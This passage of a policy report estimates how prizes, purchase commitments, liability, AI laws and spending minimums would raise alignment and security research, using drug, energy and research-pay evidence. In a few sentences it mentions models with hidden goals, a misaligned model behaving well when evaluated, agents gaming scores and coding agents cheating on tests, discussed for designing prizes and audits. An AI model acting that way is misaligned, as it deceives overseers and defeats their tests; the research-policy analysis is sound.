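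The challenge also reserved only $8.5 million, or 29 percent of its total, for the final. Before that, seven small companies each received $1 million to help them compete, and the seven semifinal winners received $2 million each. Paying in stages made it easier for teams without much money to take part, but the sponsor took on some of the risk, as it would with a grant.

### A purchase commitment for security tools

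Security companies, like drug companies, sell their products, so the medical elasticities can serve as a starting point. In an invented example, companies sell $500 million a year of tools for repairing flaws in hospital software and spend 20 percent of that, or $100 million, on research. A government then credibly promises to buy another $100 million of the tools a year. The 20 percent is close to the 19.7 percent average for the drug companies in Frank and Graham's sample.

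If none of the government's purchases replace other sales, the market grows by 20 percent. With an elasticity of 1, research also grows by 20 percent, or $20 million a year. With an elasticity of 0.25, research grows by about 4.7 percent (1.2^0.25 ≈ 1.047). The last column of the table assumes that hospitals would have bought half the tools anyway, so the market grows by only 10 percent.

| Elasticity | Added research, all purchases new | Added research, half of purchases new |
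|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $4.7 million | $2.4 million |
| 1 | $20 million | $10 million |
| 1.5 | $31 million | $15 million |

Each dollar of purchases therefore adds between 2 and 31 cents of research. Finkelstein's estimate of 6 cents is within this range but covers only clinical trials. The calculation assumes that research spending grows at the same rate as the number of new products. If extra products cost more to develop, as Dubois and colleagues suggest for drugs, spending could rise faster than the number of products.

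This is much less research than the 50 cents to $2 that a grant dollar might add. But the government also receives $100 million of security tools each year, so the research is an extra benefit if it needs those tools. If it mainly wants research, a grant is probably cheaper, unless it can't judge applicants well in advance and would waste much of the money on failed projects.

A ten-year promise to buy will also attract less investment if companies expect a new government to cancel it after a year. Software companies can develop products much faster than drug companies, so they could respond sooner, but they could also more easily sell the government a slightly altered version of an existing product. The government could make this harder by setting performance requirements, such as paying only for tools that repair a minimum share of secretly planted flaws without breaking the software.

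Finkelstein thought that vaccine companies could expand trials without taking researchers from other projects, because trials mainly need money and volunteers. Security research depends more on skilled engineers. If they are scarce, a larger market for hospital tools may draw some of them away from work on other defensive tools.

### Why the drug elasticity does not fit alignment

An elasticity is not informative when a market starts from almost nothing. Filson and colleagues give the example of infant hepatitis B vaccination, which rose from almost nothing to 90 percent over a decade. Trials increased from 1.25 to 3.25 a year, but dividing that increase by an almost infinite percentage rise in demand gives an elasticity of about zero. A new market for independent alignment methods would have the same problem. Its main potential buyers are the few companies that train the most capable models,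 and they can do much of the research themselves.

The medical studies also give little reason to expect market rewards to produce basic research. A larger drug market led to more trials and products, but the evidence that it increased earlier-stage research is weak or negative. A purchase commitment could plausibly help alignment work that is close to a product, such as tools for monitoring AI agents. Research on why models become misaligned is more like the biomedical science that did not increase in response to Medicare's drug coverage.

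A sponsor can offer a prize where no market exists, but needs a test to decide who has won. Such a test is hard to design for alignment as a whole, because people disagree about what would count as solving it and a badly misaligned model might behave well during an evaluation. A sponsor could still offer a prize for a narrower result.

A prize could copy the AI Cyber Challenge's use of planted flaws. A sponsor could train some models to have hidden goals, mix them with ordinary models, and ask teams to identify the altered ones and describe their goals. Scoring would be fairly simple because the sponsor would know the right answers. But a goal deliberately trained into a model may be easier to find than one that develops by accident.

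Funders could also pay for reducing a known failure, such as deception, on tests that competitors cannot see. The rules would also have to limit how much the model's usefulness could fall, because a model could avoid deceiving anyone by refusing every request. Chen and colleagues' automated research on ten alignment failures shows that this kind of scoring is feasible for failures that people can already measure. AI agents would make it easier to enter such a contest, but also to try thousands of methods until one happened to score well. Secret tests and a limit on the number of attempts would reduce that problem.

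A sponsor could also offer money for a mathematical proof. The standard of success would be clear, but the proof would be useful only to the extent that the statement it proved mattered for real AI systems, which someone would have to show separately.

### What earlier alignment prizes achieved

Past alignment prizes were small, and most relied on judges. In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, asked for ways to make an AI system report the information it has even when people cannot check its answers. The center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The contest was a cheap way to find people with promising ideas, but the judges rewarded proposals rather than working methods, and no entry solved the problem.

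The Inverse Scaling Prize of 2022 and 2023 had a more measurable goal. It offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. The organizers gave 11 third prizes but no first or second prize, because no entry met the higher standards. Researchers at Google soon found that on several of the winning tasks, performance improved again in a still larger model. The prize had identified real weaknesses, but a sponsor who announces a test years in advance risks choosing a problem that looks lasting but may disappear with the next model.

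Neither contest had a comparison group, so their results cannot show how many entrants would have done similar work anyway. They also offered far less prize money than the AI Cyber Challenge, and an entry could be just a written proposal or a set of test questions. The number of entries per dollar is therefore a poor guide to what a $10 million prize for a working method would bring.

If money is the only motive, a $10 million prize would produce at most about a dollar of research for each dollar the sponsor expects to pay. Suppose competitors think there is a 30 percent chance that anyone will win. Their combined expected winnings are $3 million, so they should not spend more than that in total, and the sponsor also expects to pay $3 million. If competitors had already planned half of the work, the limit on additional research would fall to 50 cents per expected dollar.

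Spending could exceed this limit if researchers also valued the prestige, as the agricultural medals suggest they might, or if the winner could sell the method. It could also be much lower, because university groups and nonprofits may be unable to pay a year of salaries and computing costs in the hope of winning, and a $10 million prize would have little effect on large AI companies. For alignment, a reasonable guess is 20 cents to $1 of additional research per expected prize dollar, but no measured elasticity supports it.

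## How much could regulation add?

Regulation can increase research by making harm expensive, so that companies look for ways to cause less of it, or by requiring the research directly. Economists have measured the first effect in the energy sector, where a 10 percent rise in energy prices has led to roughly 3.5 to 7 percent more patents on cleaner or more efficient technology. Current AI laws mostly require companies to publish safety plans and report incidents, which compliance staff can do without much new research. A rule that set a minimum share of spending for safety research could have a much larger effect. Raising that share from 5 to 15 percent would nominally triple the research.

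### How energy patents followed energy prices

Energy prices are a useful stand-in for regulation because a pollution tax would raise them. *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (Popp 2002) uses US patents from 1970 to 1994, a period that includes the oil crises of the 1970s. For each energy technology, such as solar power, it relates the technology's share of all successful US patent applications by domestic inventors to current and past energy prices. Using a share removes the effect of changes common to every field, such as a new patent law. It also measures redirection in the strict sense, because it compares energy patents with all other patents.

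*Lessons From Patents* (Popp 2003), a later review of this work, reports a long-run elasticity of 0.354. This means that a 10 percent rise in energy prices increased an energy technology's share of patents by about 3.5 percent (not percentage points).

The full effect took years to arrive because inventors respond to the prices they expect, and in Popp's model they form those expectations gradually from past prices. Each year brings about 17 percent of the remaining effect, so 43 percent of the full effect arrives within three years and 61 percent within five. The elasticity over three years is therefore only about 0.15.

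Some technologies responded much faster. Solar patents rose from 10 in 1972 to 218 in 1975. In a 1999 draft of the paper, Popp suggested that part of this early increase came from ideas inventors already had, which high prices made worth selling. AI companies could respond to a new rule in the same way, by publishing or deploying safety methods they had already developed. That might reduce harm, but it would not add research.

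Patenting in most of the energy technologies peaked in the late 1970s, although energy prices kept rising until 1981. Later patents also attracted fewer citations than expected, even allowing for the shorter time other inventors had to cite them. Popp took this as evidence of diminishing returns, meaning good new ideas became harder to find as more people worked on the same technologies. Popp therefore predicted in the draft that a new policy would cause only a short burst of patenting, not a lasting rise in its growth rate.

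The elasticity also depends on the model of these diminishing returns. It was 0.587 in the 1999 draft, which used somewhat different technologies and a simpler treatment of past prices. When Popp replaced the citation-based measure of research quality with a time trend, higher energy prices appeared to reduce energy research.

### Car companies and fuel prices

Popp's study covers only the United States, so other changes there that coincided with the price rises could distort the result. Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon taxes, path dependency and directed technical change*, reduced this problem by studying car patents across 80 countries. Fuel taxes vary widely between countries, so a car company that sells mostly in high-tax countries faces a higher fuel price than one that sells mostly elsewhere in the same year.

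Many patents have little value, so the economists counted only inventions with patent filings in Europe, Japan and the United States. A 2012 draft reports about 6,500 such inventions since 1978 in "clean" technologies, such as electric and hybrid cars, and about 18,500 in "dirty" ones, which improve the combustion engine. Companies facing higher fuel prices produced more clean inventions and fewer dirty ones. The effect on inventions that made combustion engines more fuel-efficient was in between.

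Companies that had produced more clean inventions tended to produce more of them later, and the same was true of dirty inventions. Being located near other inventors in a field had a similar effect. If AI research works this way, a rule that increases safety research early could have lasting benefits, because each project would make the next one easier. But companies that have mostly done capability research would also tend to continue with it unless the rule was strong.

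### Who does the extra research?

Dugoua and Gerarden (2025), in *Induced innovation, inventors, and the energy transition*, followed individual inventors to see who responds to higher prices. They studied electricity, where expensive natural gas makes solar, wind and nuclear power more competitive. Gas prices differ between countries partly because gas is hard to transport. When new drilling methods produced a glut in the United States, for example, prices fell in North America from 2009 but stayed high elsewhere for years.

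In the economists' October 2023 draft, a 10 percent rise in gas prices led inventors who already had clean patents to produce about 5 percent more of them. It also increased the number of new clean inventors by up to 6 percent, depending on their background. When the economists used only the price changes caused by the drilling boom, they estimated elasticities between 0.16 and 0.96 for existing inventors, depending mainly on how they counted patents. The estimates were highest when they gave more weight to frequently cited patents.

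Dugoua and Gerarden then estimated the effect of a carbon price of $51 a ton, which would add 54 percent to the average price of gas. The table gives the results from the October 2023 draft.

| Inventor's earlier patents | Share of all clean patents | Response to a 10% higher gas price | Share of patents added by the carbon price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean energy | 46% | About 5% more patents each | 71% |
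| None | 32% | About 6% more entrants | 23% |
| Outside energy | 19% | No clear effect | −1% |
| Fossil fuels, efficiency or biomass, but not clean energy | 4% | About 5% more entrants | 7% |

People already in the field produced less than half of all clean patents but would account for most of the increase. Their share of the increase ranges from 61 to 87 percent across the versions of the calculation in the published paper's online appendix.

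The estimated increase was about a third in a July 2023 draft, 26 percent in the October draft and 36 percent in the published version, according to its appendix. Dividing the last two figures by the 54 percent price rise gives elasticities of 0.48 and 0.67. Dugoua and Gerarden warn that the true effect could be smaller if each additional patent or inventor is harder to obtain than the last.

Higher gas prices increased fossil fuel patents as well as clean energy patents. The appendix shows that when prices rose 10 percent, inventors with fossil fuel patents produced about 3 percent more of them, while energy inventors produced fewer patents outside energy. In the car study, by contrast, dirty inventions fell. One likely reason is that expensive gas also rewards inventors who find ways to burn less of it. A rule that made AI mistakes expensive could similarly encourage capability research,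 because a more capable model may make fewer mistakes.

On average, only 10 percent of energy inventors patented in both clean energy and other energy technologies, while 30 percent patented only in clean energy and 60 percent only in the others. AI researchers may find it easier to switch, since alignment and capability research use many of the same skills and tools. But if AI resembles energy, a new rule would, in its first few years, mostly bring more work from existing safety researchers, who may already be working at full capacity.

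### Carbon markets, fixed standards and bans

Many of the energy price changes used in the price studies had nothing to do with regulation. In *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change*, Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016) studied an actual rule, the European Union's carbon market, which makes companies hold a permit for each ton of carbon dioxide they emit. The rule covers only installations above certain sizes, so they could compare regulated companies with similar ones it didn't cover.

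The carbon market increased low-carbon patents at regulated companies by as much as 10 percent. These companies did not reduce their other patenting, and the market had no measurable effect on other companies. Because regulated companies held only a small share of low-carbon patents, Europe's total rose by less than 1 percent. We can't turn this into an elasticity, because the companies had paid no carbon price before the market began.

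AI laws also cover only a few companies, but those companies do a large share of the research on advanced models. A 10 percent increase at the leading developers would therefore matter much more for AI safety than the same increase at regulated companies did for low-carbon technology.

How a rule is written also affects what kind of research it produces. Before 1990, most new US coal plants had to install scrubbers that removed 90 percent of the sulfur dioxide from their smoke. According to Popp's review, inventors made scrubbers cheaper to run but no better at removing pollution, since a plant gained nothing by exceeding 90 percent. A 1990 law introduced tradable pollution permits, which let companies choose how to reduce their emissions. Inventors patented fewer scrubbers after that, but the new designs removed more sulfur dioxide, and in 1995 power plants installed 11 scrubbers that removed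 at least 95 percent.

An AI law that required models to pass a fixed safety test could have the same weakness as the scrubber rule. Companies would look for the cheapest way to pass, and might produce many patents or papers while doing so. A rule that kept rewarding improvement beyond the minimum would be more useful, but it would need a measure of safety that stays meaningful when companies try hard to score well on it. ITIF's *What do we know about environmental innovation* (2019) cites a study in which market-based policies consistently led to more innovation than other rules, and adds that clear performance standards are also important.

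A binding phase-out goes further than a price or a standard. The 1987 Montreal Protocol committed countries to reduce production of CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, and later amendments turned the reductions into a near-total ban. In an earlier study, Dugoua compared research on CFC substitutes with research on chemicals that the treaty did not affect. Patents and scientific articles on the substitutes rose sharply after countries signed the treaty. This is evidence against the common view that governments agreed to the treaty because companies already had good substitutes.

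The treaty covered a short list of chemicals that inspectors could identify and that a small number of companies made. A similar AI treaty might ban the release of any model that can deceive its users, but regulators have no equivalent of a chemical test for that. A phase-out is more realistic as a way to promote defensive tools. Governments could, for example, set a date after which they ban software written in programming languages that allow certain memory errors, which would create demand for tools that convert old code.

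### Liability as a price on harm

An energy price encourages research because a company pays for every unit it uses, has a good idea of what the next unit will cost, and saves money whenever it uses less. AI has no equivalent price. The closest candidate is liability, which makes a company pay for the harm its systems cause. For each possible kind of harm, the company's expected cost is

probability of harm × size of the damage × chance that the company has to pay

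Safety research lowers the first two terms, while a liability law raises the third, the chance that the company has to pay. Suppose a law makes it easier for injured people to win in court, raising that chance from 20 to 30 percent. The company's expected cost from harm then rises by half. With an elasticity of 0.35 to 0.7, its spending on research to prevent that harm would eventually grow by 15 to 33 percent. A company that spends $500 million a year on such research would add $76 million to $164 million a year.

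Much of a company's response to liability would probably be changes to how it sells and runs its products, rather than research. Popp estimated that new technology accounted for only about a third of the fall in energy use after a price rise, and existing ways of using less energy accounted for the rest. An AI company could likewise stop selling to hospitals, add warnings or restrict what its agents can do. These changes might prevent more harm than research would, but they would not lead to new alignment methods.

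Liability is also much weaker for very large harms, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. In an invented example, a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion in damage, so the expected damage is $1 billion a year. If the company is worth $500 billion, its expected loss is at most $50 million a year, or 5 percent of the expected damage. Requiring insurance could help, but no insurer could cover $10 trillion either.

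Liability would therefore mostly encourage research on harms that are frequent, limited in size and easy to trace, such as those from bad financial advice or insecure code. Some of this overlaps with alignment research, since a company liable for its chatbot's false statements has a reason to study why models make them. The case that liability would encourage defensive tools is stronger. If software companies had to pay for damage from security flaws they could have found, they would have a clear reason to buy or develop tools that find such flaws.

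### What current AI laws require

Companies face reporting duties in New York, California and Illinois (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026), and some will soon face audits in Illinois (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The European Commission gained its main enforcement powers over general-purpose models in August 2026 (The Next Web, August 2026).

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main duties for large developers |
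|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits |
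| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | The Commission can enforce them since August 2026 | Test models, reduce serious risks, secure models against attack, report serious incidents |

The maximum fines in New York and the EU differ greatly. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2 percent of such a developer's revenue. The EU can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €20 billion in revenue could be fined up to €600 million. A company that already follows the rules avoids no further fines by making its models safer.

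Most duties in the US laws need lawyers, policy specialists and engineers who investigate incidents. The next table gives a judgment of where new research might also be needed.

| Duty | Work it mainly creates | Research it could require |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Writing and legal review | Little, unless the framework commits the company to solving a technical problem |
| Report incidents | Investigation and record-keeping | Better ways to monitor AI agents, if the company must actively look for incidents |
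| Protect whistleblowers | Legal and personnel work | None |
| Pay for an independent audit | Checking documents and procedures | Tests for hidden misaligned behavior, if auditors must judge the model itself |
| Test models and reduce serious risks | Running evaluations and adding safeguards | Evaluation methods, oversight and alignment training |
| Secure models against attack | Security engineering | Protection of model weights against the most capable attackers |

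A reporting duty can discourage research, because a company that looks less carefully for incidents will have fewer to report. Audits encourage research if the auditor can object to weak monitoring. The EU's duties are the most likely to require new methods, since nobody yet knows how to test reliably for every serious risk. How much research they produce will depend on whether the Commission accepts existing tests as good enough.

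Evidence from pollution rules suggests that compliance spending leads to only a little research. Popp's review cites a 1997 study of US industries by Jaffe and Palmer, who found that when an industry's spending on pollution control rose by 10 percent, its research on the subject rose by about 1.5 percent. They found no link between this spending and patents. If the same elasticity of 0.15 applied to AI, doubling compliance spending would increase safety research by about 11 percent.

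It is too early to measure these laws' effects. California's took effect less than a year ago, and safety's share of conference papers was already rising quickly before then. Comparing companies just above and below the revenue threshold would be a good test in principle, but too few companies train advanced models for the comparison to give a clear answer.

Other parts of the EU law will not create much demand for some time. The duties for high-risk AI systems, such as some that employers use to choose staff, include accuracy and cybersecurity requirements, but the EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). Companies that sell testing and security tools may start work before then if they believe the new dates will hold, but the postponement gives them a reason to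 doubt that.

### Requiring a minimum share for safety

A government could also require AI developers to spend a minimum share of their research budgets or computing power on safety. None of the laws above does this. The direct effect of such a rule follows from arithmetic, so estimating it does not require an elasticity. If safety's share rises from *s* to *s*′ and the total budget changes from *B* to *B*′, safety spending is multiplied by

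(*s*′/*s*) × (*B*′/*B*)

Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on research, 5 percent of it on safety, and a new rule requires 15 percent. The company can keep its total budget the same and cut capability research, or it can increase the total to avoid that cut.

| | Before the rule | Same total budget | Same capability research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | $0.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $1.68 billion |
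| Capability research | $9.5 billion | $8.5 billion | $9.5 billion |
| Total | $10 billion | $10 billion | $11.18 billion |
| Increase in safety research | – | 200% | 235% |

If the total budget stays the same, safety research triples and capability research falls by 10.5 percent. A company could also respond by shrinking its budget or moving research to a country without the rule, but safety research would still grow unless the total covered by the rule fell by at least two-thirds.

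The effect of requiring a minimum share for safety depends heavily on a company's starting share. Safety accounted for about 6 percent of Anthropic's research computing power during one week in July 2026. If that is typical, a 15 percent minimum would multiply the computing power used for safety by 2.5. A company already at 15 percent would not have to change, and one at 20 percent might see the minimum as permission to do less.

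A minimum share also keeps pace with capability research, unlike a grant or a one-time price rise. If a company doubles its total budget every year, its required safety spending doubles too.

Tripling funding would less than triple what researchers learn. In Gan's model of shared computing power, raising safety's share from 5 to 15 percent speeds up safety learning by only 37 percent. Qualified researchers may also be scarce, and companies could relabel existing work to meet a required minimum.

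Regulators would have to choose what to measure. Computing power is easier to measure than research effort, but a company could meet a computing quota by running the same safety tests thousands of times. Some valuable work, such as mathematical proofs of how a training method behaves, may also need very little computing. A quota based on the whole research budget would include salaries, but it would give accountants more room to decide which projects count. The rule would also have to state how much of the cost of dual-purpose work, such as training on human feedback, a company could count toward its quota.

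### The range that the evidence supports

Energy studies support a long-run elasticity of about 0.35 to 0.7 for rules that act as a price on harm. The low end is Popp's estimate, and the high end is close to the published result of Dugoua and Gerarden. A better lower limit over three years is 0.15, because the inventors Popp studied responded slowly. AI researchers may respond faster, since their experiments rarely require building new industrial plants.

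| Rule | Assumed change | Added safety research within about three years | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Expected cost of harm rises by half | 6% to 33% | Energy elasticities of 0.15 to 0.7 |
| Reporting and audits | Compliance spending doubles | 0% to 11% | Jaffe and Palmer's elasticity, and their finding of no effect on patents |
| Minimum share | Share rises from 5% to 15% | 200% in spending | Arithmetic, with the same total budget |

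The liability figures apply only to research on harms that companies would have to pay for. If half of a company's safety research were on such harms and the other half did not change, its total safety research would grow by 3 to 16 percent. The reporting figures assume that compliance spending is already substantial, since a percentage increase from almost nothing would be meaningless.

A reasonable guess is that the reporting and audit laws now in place increase safety research at covered companies by 0 to 10 percent. The upper limit is similar to the carbon market's effect on regulated companies, although that market charged them for every ton of pollution and AI laws have no such charge. Stricter EU enforcement could push the effect above this range, particularly if the Commission rejected weak evaluations.

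## How much of the money would become additional research?

Some of a new research budget goes to higher pay for people who would have done the work anyway, and some goes to existing work under a new name. A reasonable guess is that 30 to 70 percent of new spending on alignment would become additional research within about three years, and perhaps 40 to 80 percent of new spending on defensive tools. Both ranges are judgments, because nobody appears to have measured how the number of good alignment researchers responds to pay.

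### How higher pay absorbs part of a budget

Spending on researchers equals their number multiplied by their average pay. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, used this fact to criticize US research subsidies. If the number of scientists is fixed, one company can hire more only if another has fewer, so a subsidy for every company goes entirely to higher pay.

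In practice, higher pay attracts at least some new people. Let *B* be the budget, *N* the number of researchers and *w* their pay, so that

*B* = *N* × *w*

For small changes, the percentages add up:

%Δ*B* = %Δ*N* + %Δ*w*

If the supply elasticity of researchers is *e*, then 1 percent higher pay brings *e* percent more researchers, so %Δ*w* = %Δ*N*/*e*. Substituting this into the previous line and rearranging gives

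%Δ*N* = *e*/(1 + *e*) × %Δ*B*

| Supply elasticity *e* | Added researchers from a 1% larger budget | Rise in pay from a 1% larger budget | Added researchers from a doubled budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33% | 0.67% | 26% |
| 1 | 0.50% | 0.50% | 41% |
| 2 | 0.67% | 0.33% | 59% |
| 4 | 0.80% | 0.20% | 74% |

The formula assumes that everyone in the field gets the higher pay. If employers could offer higher pay only to new recruits, more of the money would become additional research, but existing staff would probably notice and ask for the same pay.

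A funder looking only at its own grants would barely notice this loss. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers who earn $200,000 each, and a new program adds $20 million. With a supply elasticity of 1, pay rises to about $210,000. The program can then hire 95 people, close to the 100 it planned for, but the other employers, whose budgets have not changed, can now afford only 953. The field therefore grows by only about 49 researchers.

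Using data from 1981 to 2004, Wilson's *Beggar Thy Neighbor?* found that US state tax credits for research increased research within the state, but that nearly all of the increase came from other states. An evaluation of one state's credit could therefore find a large increase in research even if the national total had grown very little.

### What happened to scientists' pay

*Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998), the best-known evidence on pay, compared US census data on scientists' pay with changes in government research spending. Between 1980 and 1984, the defense buildup raised federal research spending by 11 percent relative to GDP. According to Romer, Goolsbee's estimates imply that this increased physicists' pay by 6.2 percent and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5 percent. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* notes that engineers in fields with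 little connection to defense, such as mining and civil engineering, got no such raise.

These figures give a rough estimate of the supply elasticity. If federal money had paid for all the work of physicists, higher pay would have absorbed 6.2/11, or 56 percent, of the increase in spending, which implies an elasticity of about 0.8. The same calculation for aeronautical engineers gives 1.2. Both estimates are probably too high. Other employers also hired these people, so total spending on them rose by less than 11 percent, and higher pay absorbed a larger share of the increase.

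Across all research, the loss was smaller. Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of the effect of research policy may be 30 to 50 percent too high. That would leave 67 to 77 percent of the estimated effect (1/1.5 to 1/1.3), which corresponds to an elasticity between 2 and 3.3. Physicists and aeronautical engineers depended unusually heavily on defense money, which may explain why their pay rose more than average.

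Later studies disagree about how much of the money goes into higher pay instead of more research. Moretti and colleagues found that research jobs rose about as much as research spending, though their estimate is imprecise. *Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?* (Lokshin and Mohnen, 2013) found that a Dutch tax scheme that covers part of research staff's wages did raise their pay. The elasticity of pay with respect to the share of wages covered was 0.2 in the short run and 0.24 in the long run.

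The share of the subsidy that goes to higher pay depends on how much of the wage the scheme covers, so an elasticity of 0.2 does not mean that the share was a fifth. If the scheme covers 40 percent of a wage and the government raises this by a tenth, to 44 percent, the elasticity implies that pay rises by 2 percent, which is about half of the additional 4 percent. If the scheme covers only 20 percent, the same increase of a tenth adds 2 percent of the wage, and the implied rise in pay absorbs all of it.

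The supply of researchers is usually more elastic over a decade than over a year, partly because of immigration. US universities awarded about 12,500 doctorates in natural science and engineering in 1986 and 19,000 in 1995. In Romer's figures, doctorates awarded to noncitizens doubled to 9,000, while those awarded to citizens rose only from about 8,000 to 10,000. A funder that can support researchers in any country will therefore probably lose less money to higher pay than one that must spend its money at home.

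Alignment also has an advantage over physics as a whole, because it is a small field that can recruit from a much larger one. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people do alignment research and another 49,000 AI researchers have most of the necessary skills. If 10 percent higher pay in alignment persuaded one in 200 of the others to switch, alignment would gain 245 people, an elasticity of about 2.5. They would mostly be giving up capability research, so this would also be redirection in the strict sense. How much of alignment funders' money goes to higher pay instead of more research therefore depends on how willing researchers are to change topics.

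### What it costs to change a scientist's direction

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, measured this willingness in medical research. The NIH mostly lets scientists choose what to propose, but it also sets aside money for particular topics and invites applications. NIH staff told Myers that they often use these targeted calls to fill gaps where the agency has no active grants. Alignment funders similarly want work that scientists would not otherwise choose.

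Myers scored how far each scientist would have to move from their earlier work to apply for a grant by comparing the wording of each funding call with the abstracts of their earlier papers, giving more weight to rare terms. Myers then estimated how the chance of applying depended on this distance and on the money available. A large sum also attracts competitors, which discourages some applicants and can make scientists look less interested in money than they are, so Myers included expected competition in the model.

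Scientists' choice of topic depended much less on money than on how close the topic was to their earlier work. Persuading a scientist to move one standard deviation further from that work took four times as much funding, or an extra $1 million a year, according to the abstract of a 2018 draft in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). Dinerstein's *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* (2019) describes such a move as work that is 30 percent less similar. For example, a scientist might switch from testing a vaccine for one virus in a certain animal to testing one for a different virus in the same animal. These grants typically last four years, so a change that most outsiders would consider small takes roughly $4 million in extra funding.

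A 30 percent change in exchange for 300 percent more money implies an elasticity of about 0.1, which matches the figure in Myers's later lecture slides. This elasticity measures how far one scientist's topic moves, so it is the wrong value for *e* in the formula for pay, which concerns how many people join a field.

The extra $4 million also pays for research, so it is not all wasted. Myers's published abstract suggests that more productive scientists apply for targeted grants, which may more than offset the cost of getting them to switch. According to Dinerstein, the grants in the earlier draft led to 16 to 24 percent more publications of about the same quality. Myers cautions that the results apply to targeted calls at the scale the NIH used. A much larger program would have to attract scientists whose work was further from the target topic.

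How long the change lasts is less clear. According to Dinerstein's summary of the draft, many scientists went back to their main interests when the grant ended, but according to Myers's 2024 slides, the changes persist. If the first account is right, a funder would have to keep paying to keep people in alignment research.

Larger grants alone would probably not make researchers change topics. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked US professors what they would do with an unexpected grant of random size and length. A 15 to 30 percent difference in either changed the chance that they would choose a given strategy by only 1 or 2 percentage points. Larger grants made them more likely to say they would expand their current projects, and smaller ones made them more likely to say they would try something less related. The answers were hypothetical, but they suggest that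 a grant program changes the direction of research mainly through who applies.

Switching topics may take less money and effort in AI than in biomedicine. One piece of equipment in a biomedical laboratory often costs more than $100,000 and may be useless for another topic, whereas AI researchers can use the same computers for almost anything. Someone who trains coding agents also knows a lot already about how such agents cheat on their tests. Still, the effort of learning a new topic matters even in fields with little laboratory work of their own. Gautheron (2023) followed 2,094 high-energy physicists from 2000 to 2019 and found that this effort shaped how they moved between topics. In clean energy, too, most of the estimated response to higher prices came from inventors already in the field.

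### What the number of applicants can and cannot show

Programs that support alignment research now turn away most applicants.

| Program | Applicants | Awards or places | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Alignment Project, first round | More than 800 | 60 | At most 7.5% |
| UK Systemic AI Safety Grants | More than 300 | 20 | At most 6.7% |
| MATS fellowship, summer 2026 | About 2,200 | About 120 | 5.5% |

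The figures for the Alignment Project come from UK AISI. Its *Strengthening AI resilience* describes the systemic safety grants, which are meant to protect infrastructure and institutions from AI risks, so they are closer to defensive work. MATS is a 12-week program that pairs people who want to do AI safety research with experienced mentors. The MATS numbers come from its own *How many applicants made it to each stage?*.

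These queues are weak evidence that funders could hire many more people without raising pay, because they count everyone who applied, while the supply elasticity concerns people who can do the work well. The same person may apply to several programs, or to one program several times. MATS has enough returning applicants to study them separately, and its *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* finds that they are more likely to get an offer. Applying also takes far less effort than learning to do the research, and some applicants may have described an existing project as alignment.

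The later stages of the UK competition are more informative. AISI's reviewers invited 101 of the 800 applicants to submit full proposals and funded 60. If the other 41 were nearly as good, the program could have grown by about two-thirds without a large drop in quality. If reviewers rejected most of them for serious weaknesses, even a small expansion would have meant lower standards. Applicants came from 42 countries but the winners came from eight, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That could reflect differences in quality, or just in who knows how to write a successful proposal.

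Mentors are another limit. MATS's *Summer 2026* lists 100 mentors for 120 fellows, so doubling the number of fellows would require either many more mentors or much less attention for each fellow. MATS's co-director, Kidd, has written that producing a researcher takes a long time and often requires an apprenticeship with one of a small number of mentors. Kidd also said that when MATS accepted about 15 percent of applicants, many of those it rejected were already very good researchers or engineers with no better option. The acceptance rate has since fallen to about a third of that. More money could therefore probably put some good people to work quickly, but far fewer than 2,000.

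The Anthropic Fellows program gives some idea of how many promising people become full-time researchers. It offers four months of funding and mentorship and does not require previous experience. In earlier groups, 25 to 50 percent of fellows received a full-time job offer from Anthropic, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. Anthropic may have had too few openings for the rest or judged that they were not ready. Either way, counting every fellow as a new alignment researcher would be too optimistic.

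The pay is equivalent to about $200,000 a year. A MATS fellow in summer 2027 will get $19,200 for 12 weeks, or $1,600 a week, plus housing and meals. Nonprofits and universities therefore have to compete with companies that can pay much more. If new grants let them match those salaries, part of the money will go to people who already work in the field.

MATS's stipend increase could help measure the supply elasticity. The new stipend is 28 percent higher than the $15,000 MATS paid fellows in summer 2026. If the elasticity is 1, the number of applicants above a fixed standard should rise by about 28 percent, on top of whatever growth would have happened anyway. That growth is hard to estimate in such a fast-changing field, and MATS is doubling each fellow's computing budget, to $24,000, which could also attract applicants. Offering different stipends in otherwise similar research tracks would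 give a clearer answer.

### Computing power as a second input

Alignment research needs computing power as well as people. If funders can buy computing power without driving up its price, less of their money goes to higher pay, because salaries are only part of the budget.

Let *s* be the share of the budget that pays for people. Suppose each researcher needs a fixed amount of computing power at a constant price. To get 1 percent more research, the funder needs 1 percent more researchers and computing power, and must raise pay by 1/*e* percent. The budget must therefore grow by 1 + *s*/*e* percent, so a 1 percent larger budget produces *e*/(*e* + *s*) percent more research. If the whole budget goes to people, *s* is 1 and this is the earlier formula.

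| Supply elasticity *e* | All of the budget for people | 70% for people | 40% for people |
|---|---|---|---|
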